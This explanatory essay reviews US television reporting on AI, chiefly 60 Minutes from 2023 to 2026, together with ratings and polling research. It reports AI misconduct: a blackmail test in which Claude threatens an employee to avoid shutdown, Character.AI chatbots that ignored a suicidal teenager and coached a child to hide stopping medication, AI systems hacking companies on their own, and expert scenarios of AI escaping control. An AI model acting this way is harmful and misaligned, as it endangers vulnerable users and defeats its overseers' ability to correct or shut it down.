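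The programme's staff read more than 300 pages of Juliana's conversations with one character. She told it 55 times that she was feeling suicidal, and her parents say it never gave her resources for getting help. Montoya said other characters had sent her daughter sexual messages and that Juliana had not started any of those exchanges.

The parents are among at least six families who sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The founders had left Google in 2021 after executives there decided their prototype chatbot was not yet safe to release. In 2024 Google rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it the right to use Character.AI's technology. Google told the programme that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Character.AI declined an interview, expressed sympathy for the families and said it had always prioritised safety.

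The conversations are strong evidence that the product failed a child in distress. It is harder to determine whether the product caused her death, a question a trial might have examined. In January 2026, CBS added a note that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits.

Alfonsi also interviewed two researchers from ParentsTogether Action, a campaigning non-profit, who had tested the platform. The group's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) explains their method. Adults opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and picked ten characters likely to appeal to each. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, dropped those that gave dull or repetitive replies, and held longer conversations with the other 26.

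In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful replies. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as risks to mental health and 44 as racism or hate speech. On the programme, one researcher put the rate at about one every five minutes.

The rate does not show how often an ordinary teenager would meet harm, because the researchers counted every harmful reply separately, and one bad conversation could add many to the total. They also kept only the livelier characters and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. The individual examples are more persuasive than the rate. One character advised a supposed 13-year-old on how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking antidepressants, which no product open to children should ever do.

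CBS also seems to have got an age wrong. It reported that a character presented as a 34-year-old art teacher made romantic advances to a researcher posing as a 10-year-old. In the non-profit's report, the child is 12, and none of the five child personas is younger.

The test took place before October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations and would direct distressed users to help. The programme's staff checked these promises and found it easy to lie about their age. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and carry on chatting for as long as they liked.

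### Hassabis's forecast

In April 2025, Pelley returned to DeepMind to interview Demis Hassabis, whom he introduced as "a genius who may hold the cards". Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Six years earlier, Kai-Fu Lee had told Pelley that AGI would not come within 30 years, if ever. Hassabis has since become more confident, saying in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that it could arrive in four years or even sooner, the early end of the range he gave Pelley.

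Hassabis also said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He argued that designing a drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. But figures of that size usually cover a drug's whole development, including trials in patients, and faster design does not shorten the time doctors need to find out whether a treatment works and is safe. He had better evidence that AI can speed up individual steps in biology, since the protein program that won him a share of a Nobel Prize had greatly sped up one of them.

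In 2023 Pelley had not asked Hassabis whether AGI might be dangerous. This time Hassabis named three dangers: people who would use AI for harm, the difficulty of controlling more autonomous systems, and a race in which companies might neglect safety. He wanted leading companies and countries to coordinate on safety limits, and he thought developers could teach AI systems values much as parents teach a child.

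The main demonstration was of Project Astra, an assistant that responds to camera images. It identified paintings that the programme had chosen and made up a story about the woman in Edward Hopper's *Automat*. This test was fairly easy, because *Automat* is famous and critics have discussed it at length. Astra also greeted Pelley with "nice to see you again". 9to5Google explained that this internal version stored details from earlier conversations.

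CBS's article wrongly describes such systems as programs that are "sent out onto the internet for months to learn for themselves" and return with unexpected skills. Engineers collect text, pictures and video and train the model on them in data centres. The article omits this training data, as Pelley's claim about Bengali did in 2023, and also omits the workers Stahl had interviewed five months earlier.

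### Amodei's warnings

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and, in 2021, founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to develop AI more safely. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he says AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and that the change will probably be broader and faster than with earlier technologies. He had previously estimated the resulting unemployment at 10 to 20 percent.

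Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) found very little evidence for this. The libertarian magazine cited Robert Atkinson, president of a technology policy institute, who calculated that losing half of those jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal labour-market turnover. The comparison is too comforting, because most people who leave a job in normal turnover can find a similar one. By then, *60 Minutes* viewers had heard Huang predict more hiring, Stahl dismiss the threat and Amodei forecast a slump. CBS's accounts of the three segments do not quote an economist.

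Amodei's warning about misuse had more evidence to support it. Days before the broadcast, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. It had earlier disclosed misuse by criminals and North Korea. Amodei said the company had detected these operations and shut them down.

Cooper's best question to Amodei was "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation. His answer was frank, but it did not explain what entitled him to keep making those decisions in the meantime.

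The segment also covered the company's safety tests. One team checks whether each new version of Claude could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Its head, Logan Graham, said such help is hard to prevent because the abilities that would help with a biological weapon usually also help with vaccines.

In another test, researchers gave Claude an email account at an invented company. Claude found out that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could stop this was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. CBS made clear that the researchers had designed the situation to leave Claude few options. Anthropic said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also tried blackmail, and that Claude stopped doing so after Anthropic made changes.

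### Other programmes

Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, the same week Hassabis shared the chemistry prize. Reporters wanted to hear about his past work, but he also used the occasion to warn that AI systems more intelligent than people might get out of control. On *CBS Saturday Morning* in April 2025, he told Brook Silva-Braga that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of taking over. Two years earlier, he had given the same interviewer no real estimate of the danger. The new number was still a personal guess, though it sounds more scientific. Hinton compared people to someone who owns a cute tiger cub and can't be sure it won't want to kill its owner when it grows up.

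Oprah Winfrey's special for ABC, *AI and the Future of Us*, aired on 12 September 2024. She interviewed Altman, Bill Gates, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against careless technology companies, and the director of the FBI, who talked about crime. Altman said the government should start working out how to test AI systems, as it does with aircraft and medicines. Six days later, Netflix released *What's Next? The Future with Bill Gates*, whose first episode is about AI. Gates listens to people more worried than he is, including the film director James Cameron. He was not a neutral host, because he co-founded Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI.

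Jon Stewart was blunter about jobs on *The Daily Show* on 1 April 2024. He contrasted executives' promises to cure diseases and solve climate change with their admissions that AI would replace workers. His guest was Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices monopolies. Stewart told her that Apple, which produced his previous programme, had asked him not to interview her and would not have let him do that evening's piece on AI.

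### Criticism of the programme and the case for its warnings

*60 Minutes* faces a milder form of the same problem because it needs companies to give it access. A blog post by Khan Academy, the non-profit behind Khanmigo, shows how closely a subject can work with the programme. Khan Academy's staff helped the producers plan a demonstration of its writing tool and suggested using an essay that Cooper had written about his mother when he was 11. The post also uses the segment to advertise the tool. The demonstration was charming, but it could not show whether pupils learn more with Khanmigo.

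The education newsletter Second Breakfast complained that Cooper never pressed the founder, Sal Khan, on what he had learned in the decade since his first appearance on the programme. In an interview that the Miami Herald reprinted, Khan later conceded that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for many students because they hardly used it. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he replies that he meant the first version and that it worked as intended for students who engaged with it. Schools were trying that version when Cooper visited, so he could have asked how many pupils used it.

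Sama and Character.AI, by contrast, refused to be interviewed. Without a chief executive to film, the correspondents had to look harder, and the segments about these companies contained the best evidence of the two years: contract documents, hundreds of pages of conversations and a check of a company's promises.

Critics had objected since 2023 to the programme's habit of describing software as if it were a person, and Cooper's segment did so again. CBS states that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, then reports that Anthropic's researchers saw patterns of activity in it that they "identified as panic". Researchers label such a pattern by finding which texts activate it, so a "panic" pattern shows that the model represents the idea of panic and may use it in choosing what to write, but not that it feels panic. Describing software as a person can also obscure the responsibility of the people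 who made it. Juliana Peralta's parents likened the chatbots to a digital predator, but her mother also blamed the adults who had programmed them.

Another weakness was the choice of interviewees. CBS's written accounts of the Hassabis and Anthropic segments quote nobody from outside the two companies, even though Amodei said in the Anthropic segment that too few people were making the decisions about AI. Viewers did not hear from researchers who doubt that AGI is near, critics who think Anthropic itself is too reckless, or officials who might regulate it.

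This makes it harder to judge the charge that such warnings are marketing. Reason argues that regulation would suit Anthropic, which can afford to comply when smaller rivals cannot. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar accusation about the report on Chinese hackers, saying its authors wanted to scare legislators into regulating freely available models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released such models.

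Cooper asked Amodei about the charge of "safety theater". Amodei answered that people could verify some of his claims now, while others depended on the future, and added that "we're calling it as best we can". The magazine Reason called this equivocation, but the distinction is fair, because other researchers can repeat the blackmail test but nobody can yet check a five-year forecast about jobs. Cooper's segment would have been stronger if an outsider had checked at least one of Amodei's claims.

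Anthropic's conduct leaves its motives for warning about AI unclear. Rogelberg reports that the company gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation, which suggests that its warnings are sincere, but that group also opposes others backed by OpenAI's investors. Amodei has said that businesses value trust, so a warning can be sincere and also help sales, and helping sales would not make it false.

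There is also a good case for broadcasting what these executives say. American law did not require them to test their products for safety, so the public depended heavily on what they chose to disclose. Later interviewers can hold them to predictions they made on camera. Hinton, who no longer worked for Google, was giving much the same warning about losing control of AI.

Interviewers in the executives' segments mostly did not ask for anything checkable. After Hinton told Silva-Braga that AI companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research, CBS News did ask the leading laboratories what share they devoted to it, and none gave a number.

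## The 2026 season, and what is known about the effect on viewers

When *60 Minutes* opened its 59th season on 13 September 2026, three of the correspondents behind its best-known AI reports were gone. Scott Pelley had interviewed Hinton, Pichai and Hassabis, Anderson Cooper had interviewed Amodei, and Sharyn Alfonsi had reported on Character.AI. Paramount, which owns CBS, put Bari Weiss in charge of CBS News in late 2025. She made Nick Bilton, a former technology columnist and documentary-maker, executive producer of *60 Minutes*, according to AP's *'60 Minutes' opens 59th season on CBS* (2026). CBS dismissed Alfonsi and another correspondent, Cecilia Vega, and Cooper chose to leave. CBS News (2026) reported that the network fired Pelley in June 2026, a day after he confronted Bilton.

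Bilton called Pelley's conduct insubordination. Pelley said he was defending the programme's journalism, according to NPR's *Firings at CBS' '60 Minutes' reflect the fight for media control* (2026). He also accused the new managers of telling him to put falsehoods into a politically sensitive story, which CBS denied. *'60 Minutes' starts fresh following a summer of turmoil* (Nover, 2026) reports that other dismissed staff accused Weiss of interfering to please President Trump's administration, which CBS also denied.

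These accusations concern politics rather than AI, but Paramount's owners have interests in both. NPR reported that David Ellison and his father, Larry, needed approval from Trump's regulators to buy another media company, Warner Bros. Discovery. Larry Ellison also co-founded Oracle, which supplies data centres to OpenAI.

### Douthat's closing minute

Lesley Stahl, Bill Whitaker and Jon Wertheim stayed. Norah O'Donnell and Ross Douthat joined them as correspondents (Knapp, 2026, *‘60 Minutes' Cements Its On-Air Talent for Season 59*). Douthat, a conservative columnist from the New York Times, closed the first episode with a short talk to camera about AI. He said that "no story looms larger" and that there might be a "narrow window this year, not the next 10" to make AI safe for humanity.

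He supported this with three recent events. An AI system had taken 88 hours to solve a mathematics problem that people had struggled with for almost 100 years. Other AI systems had hacked into companies on their own. A researcher had quit a big AI company, warning that AI could wipe out the human race if it got out of control. *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut* (Gilmour, 2026) quotes his account of these events in full.

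The researcher was Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic that week. He said that people inside the leading companies were "genuinely frightened" and feared for humanity within the next two years. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that he also said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Ten months earlier, *60 Minutes* viewers had watched Amodei present Anthropic as the careful company. After Coxon's warning, Amodei called for independent monitoring of the most advanced models and for international regulation. Gilmour reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed parts of the proposal.

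Douthat told viewers they did not have to believe Coxon's "prophecy" but should believe in the narrow window. But the window matters only if something like the prophecy might come true. He also gave no reason for choosing this year. His three events suggest that AI was becoming more capable and harder to control, but none shows when it would be too late to act. The 13-minute segment could have included that question, for Coxon or for someone who disagreed with him.

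Reviewers paid more attention to the programme's upheavals than to the warning. Douthat had invited this by turning in his last lines from AI to *60 Minutes* itself, which he said had always meant journalism people could trust. Gay (2026) wrote in Newsday's *'60 Minutes': 4 takeaways from the season premiere* that the closing feature "bombs" and called the reference to AI opaque. AV Club's *Ross Douthat gets the Andy Rooney spot* (2026), whose title refers to the humorist who used to close the programme, summed up the talk as "a couple of fun facts about AI". MediaPost's *'60 Minutes' Comes Back Unchanged In Weiss Era* (2026) found little new in the programme.

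### A fuller treatment on *CBS Sunday Morning*

Two weeks later, on 27 September, *CBS Sunday Morning* aired a full report on the same fears, David Pogue's *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026). Pogue began with an incident that summer in an unmarked building in San Francisco, when, he said, AI going rogue stopped being science fiction. His main subject was AI that teaches itself to become smarter.

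CBS News' *AI risks* (2026) lists Pogue's four experts. Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner spoke about the dangers. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher known for a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and escape control. Turner is best known for a mathematical version of an argument Hinton made on PBS in 2023, that power is a useful subgoal. Pogue then asked Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group, whether people should take the warnings seriously. Ng has doubted such warnings for years, and in 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

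An even split would not necessarily have been fairer than three against one, since a reporter should not invent a balance that does not exist among experts. It matters more that viewers heard a well-qualified person answer the warning in the same report. Pelley's 2023 segment on Hinton included no such person.

### The segment on work

*60 Minutes* ran full segments on AI on 20 September, about data centres, and on 4 October, about jobs. Wertheim's October report opened with an AI-generated copy of him, according to the transcript, CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2026). The copy mentioned a meeting that week between technology executives and Trump about whether AI would end civilisation, then turned to a question it called "only slightly less grave", whether AI will take people's jobs. The real Wertheim then walked out and told viewers that the first speaker was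 not him.

The trick worked better than most of the programme's demonstrations because viewers could judge the copy for themselves and learned the truth within seconds. It was less useful as evidence about jobs, because a copy that can read an introduction may not be able to find a story, win a source's trust or notice an evasive answer.

Much of the segment concerned Americans who teach AI systems the skills they have built up over their careers. CBS News' *Will AI take your job?* (2026) heads the video with the line that humans are teaching AI how to do their jobs. Stahl had shown the low-paid version of this work in Kenya two years earlier, when she took comfort in the idea that AI would always need people to label things. But a professional in Wertheim's segment who trains a system well may be helping to replace other professionals.

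*CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) summarises the main arguments from the programme's newsletter. Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Salesforce and Meta, told Wertheim that one to three people working with AI agents could now build software that used to take dozens. She expected entry-level workers to lose their jobs first. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, was among those warning that unemployment could triple within a decade on the current course. Technology founders replied that no jobs would be lost and that people would work beside AI as they do beside cash machines and washing machines.

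This time the warning came from an economist, and it carries some weight because he is not an AI enthusiast. In 2024 he forecast that AI would add very little to productivity over ten years. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Three times that is 12 percent, near the bottom of the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei had predicted, though Amodei expected it within five years.

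The founders' example of cash machines is weaker than it sounds, because an occupation that survives one technology for a long time can still shrink because of a later one. The number of bank tellers in the United States kept growing for decades after the machines arrived, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. It has fallen since about 2010, as customers began to bank online.

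Wertheim also said that American companies had cited AI as the number one reason for layoffs so far that year. This relies on the reasons employers announce, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many people or that sales are poor. The totals are also modest so far. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month for all reasons. Such counts miss the young people whom companies never hire, who were Shih's greatest worry.

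Kim Herlihy, a trial lawyer in Ohio, gave the most useful example of how a job might change without disappearing. She uses an AI version of herself to criticise her opening statements, but told Wertheim that AI would never walk into a courtroom and deliver one to a jury. She will probably be right for some time, if only because courts decide who may address a jury, but her firm may still need fewer junior lawyers.

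### Trump on guardrails

On 8 November Douthat interviewed Trump, whose Republican Party had just lost both houses of Congress. AI was one of several subjects in CBS News' *Donald Trump, the 2026 post-midterm elections interview* (2026). Douthat asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), Trump answered that the dangers were manageable and he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he did not want rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

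That last claim is wrong, because Chinese companies do face restrictions. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, and they require security assessments for many public chatbots. Much of their purpose is to control political content, so they are not a model for preventing an AI takeover.

Trump had sounded different in September, when he said on the day of Douthat's first broadcast that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. The next day he rejected calls for stronger guardrails, claimed the industry was already regulated and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He also called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press (September 2026) reported.

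Trump's November answer was a real change of tone, but it committed him to very little, and Reuters found it unclear what level of safeguards he had in mind. Eleven days later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His concern about China stayed the same. Douthat's question had already set safety against the race with China, which made it easy to reply with that concern. A question about a specific rule, such as compulsory outside testing before release, would have been harder to answer in general terms.

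The programme returned to China on 6 December, opening with a report on the controversy over Nvidia's dealings there, according to CBS News' *Sex, Lies and Microchips; Betting on the Game* (2026).

### How many people watched

Nielsen, the company that measures American television audiences, gives a fairly good idea of how many people had the chance to hear all this.

| Episode in 2026 | AI content | Viewers | National football game before it |
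|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Douthat's closing talk | 7.94 million | Yes |
| 20 September | Segment on data centres | 6.77 million | No |
| 4 October | Segment on work | 10.2 million | Yes |

The October audience was the programme's largest since March. Seitz (2026), in *'60 Minutes' Rebounds With More Than 10 Million Viewers*, describes the episode as centred on AI, but the football game before it, between the Kansas City Chiefs and the Las Vegas Raiders, is a better explanation for the large audience. The September episode on data centres had no game before it. Katz (2026), in *‘60 Minutes’ Ratings Drop 15% Without NFL Lead-In*, notes that its audience was still 5 percent larger than that of the second episode a year earlier.

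Football also helps explain the weak start to the season. *Refurbished ‘60 Minutes’ Debuts to a 19% Ratings Drop* (Seitz and Katz, 2026) reported early figures showing a fall of a third among viewers aged 25 to 54. Some people quickly blamed Weiss. But Porter (2026), a critic of her overhaul, points out in *Weekly on-air ratings, Sept. 7-13* that the final audience was down 21 percent from the previous year's first episode, and that the audience for the football before it was down 22 percent. The league had scheduled late games on both CBS and Fox that day, and more than 20 million people watched Fox.

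A Nielsen figure is an average for the whole episode, so it does not show how many people were still watching when Douthat spoke at the end, or how many were listening. Only about 2 million of the 10.2 million viewers on 4 October were aged 25 to 54, and most of the others were older. Many people also watch segments later on YouTube, but YouTube's counts include repeat plays and plays from all over the world, so they cannot simply be added to the Nielsen figure.

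### Opinion polls

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021, and most of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said "more concerned" was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. By August 2023 it had risen to 52 percent, as Tyson and Kikuchi (2023) reported in *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. It was 51 percent in August 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025.

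Hinton's *60 Minutes* interview could not have caused the jump in concern, because it aired in October 2023, two months after the jump. Concern did not rise further in the next two polls. Stahl's report on Bing and Pelley's on Google fell within the period of the jump, but so did the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the open letter asking for a pause, Hinton's resignation from Google and hundreds of other news reports. A poll taken twice in eight months can't separate the effects of these events.

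The effect of a single broadcast would also probably be too small to show up in such a poll. An audience of 10.2 million is about 3 percent of the American population. If one viewer in ten became more concerned, a remarkable result for 13 minutes of television, the national figure would rise by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than Pew's margin of error of more than one point. A broadcast can still matter indirectly, when newspapers repeat it or legislators see it, but that influence is even harder to trace.

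Pew's question is about daily life, and a person may be concerned about AI because of jobs, privacy or fake pictures without ever thinking of extinction. Pollsters who ask more directly about extinction also get high numbers. In May 2023, 61 percent of the 4,415 American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity. But people can easily agree with a pollster's statement without thinking about the danger at other times.

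### Experiments

Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. The most relevant study tests an objection that Timnit Gebru and others raised in 2023, that stories about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and disinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked all participants how worried they were about each kind of risk.

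The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, which is that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about catastrophe leaves less for problems like biased hiring software. Participants in all groups were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

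But Gebru's objection is partly about how editors and legislatures use their limited time, which an experiment on readers cannot show. Participants also read headlines, whereas a *60 Minutes* viewer watches a famous scientist for 13 minutes. The segment might have a stronger effect than a headline, or viewers might discount it because they have time to think of objections.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants the public to know more about existential risks, used material closer to television. In surveys published in 2023, it asked people in the United States and the Netherlands what might cause human extinction, showed them an article or a news video about AI, and then asked again. More people named AI the second time. The open-ended question is a strength, because respondents weren't prompted to name AI at the start. But people who have just watched a video about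 AI and extinction can easily guess why they are being asked about extinction again. The result shows that they took in the message, but not whether they believed it or would remember it a month later.

Football broadcasts could provide a better test. CBS often shows different games in different parts of the country, and a popular game leaves many people watching when *60 Minutes* begins, even though they have not chosen a programme about AI. Researchers could compare opinion before and after an AI segment in cities with a popular late game and in cities without one. They would need very large samples, for the same reason that a national poll misses the effect, but they would at least be studying real viewers at home.

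### Whom the reports quote

Content analysis, in which researchers count what news reports cover and whom they quote, has dealt far more with articles than with television. An early example, *An Industry-Led Debate* by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), examined 760 articles from six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60 percent were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

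*60 Minutes* had a similar leaning in 2024 and 2025. In five of its seven main segments on AI, the central speaker was the founder or chief executive of the organisation that made the product. The two exceptions were the reports on Kenyan data labellers and on Character.AI. Seven segments are far too few for statistics, and the count doesn't reflect how hard the correspondent pressed each speaker. Still, when the programme's viewers heard a warning about AI in those years, it usually came from someone selling AI.
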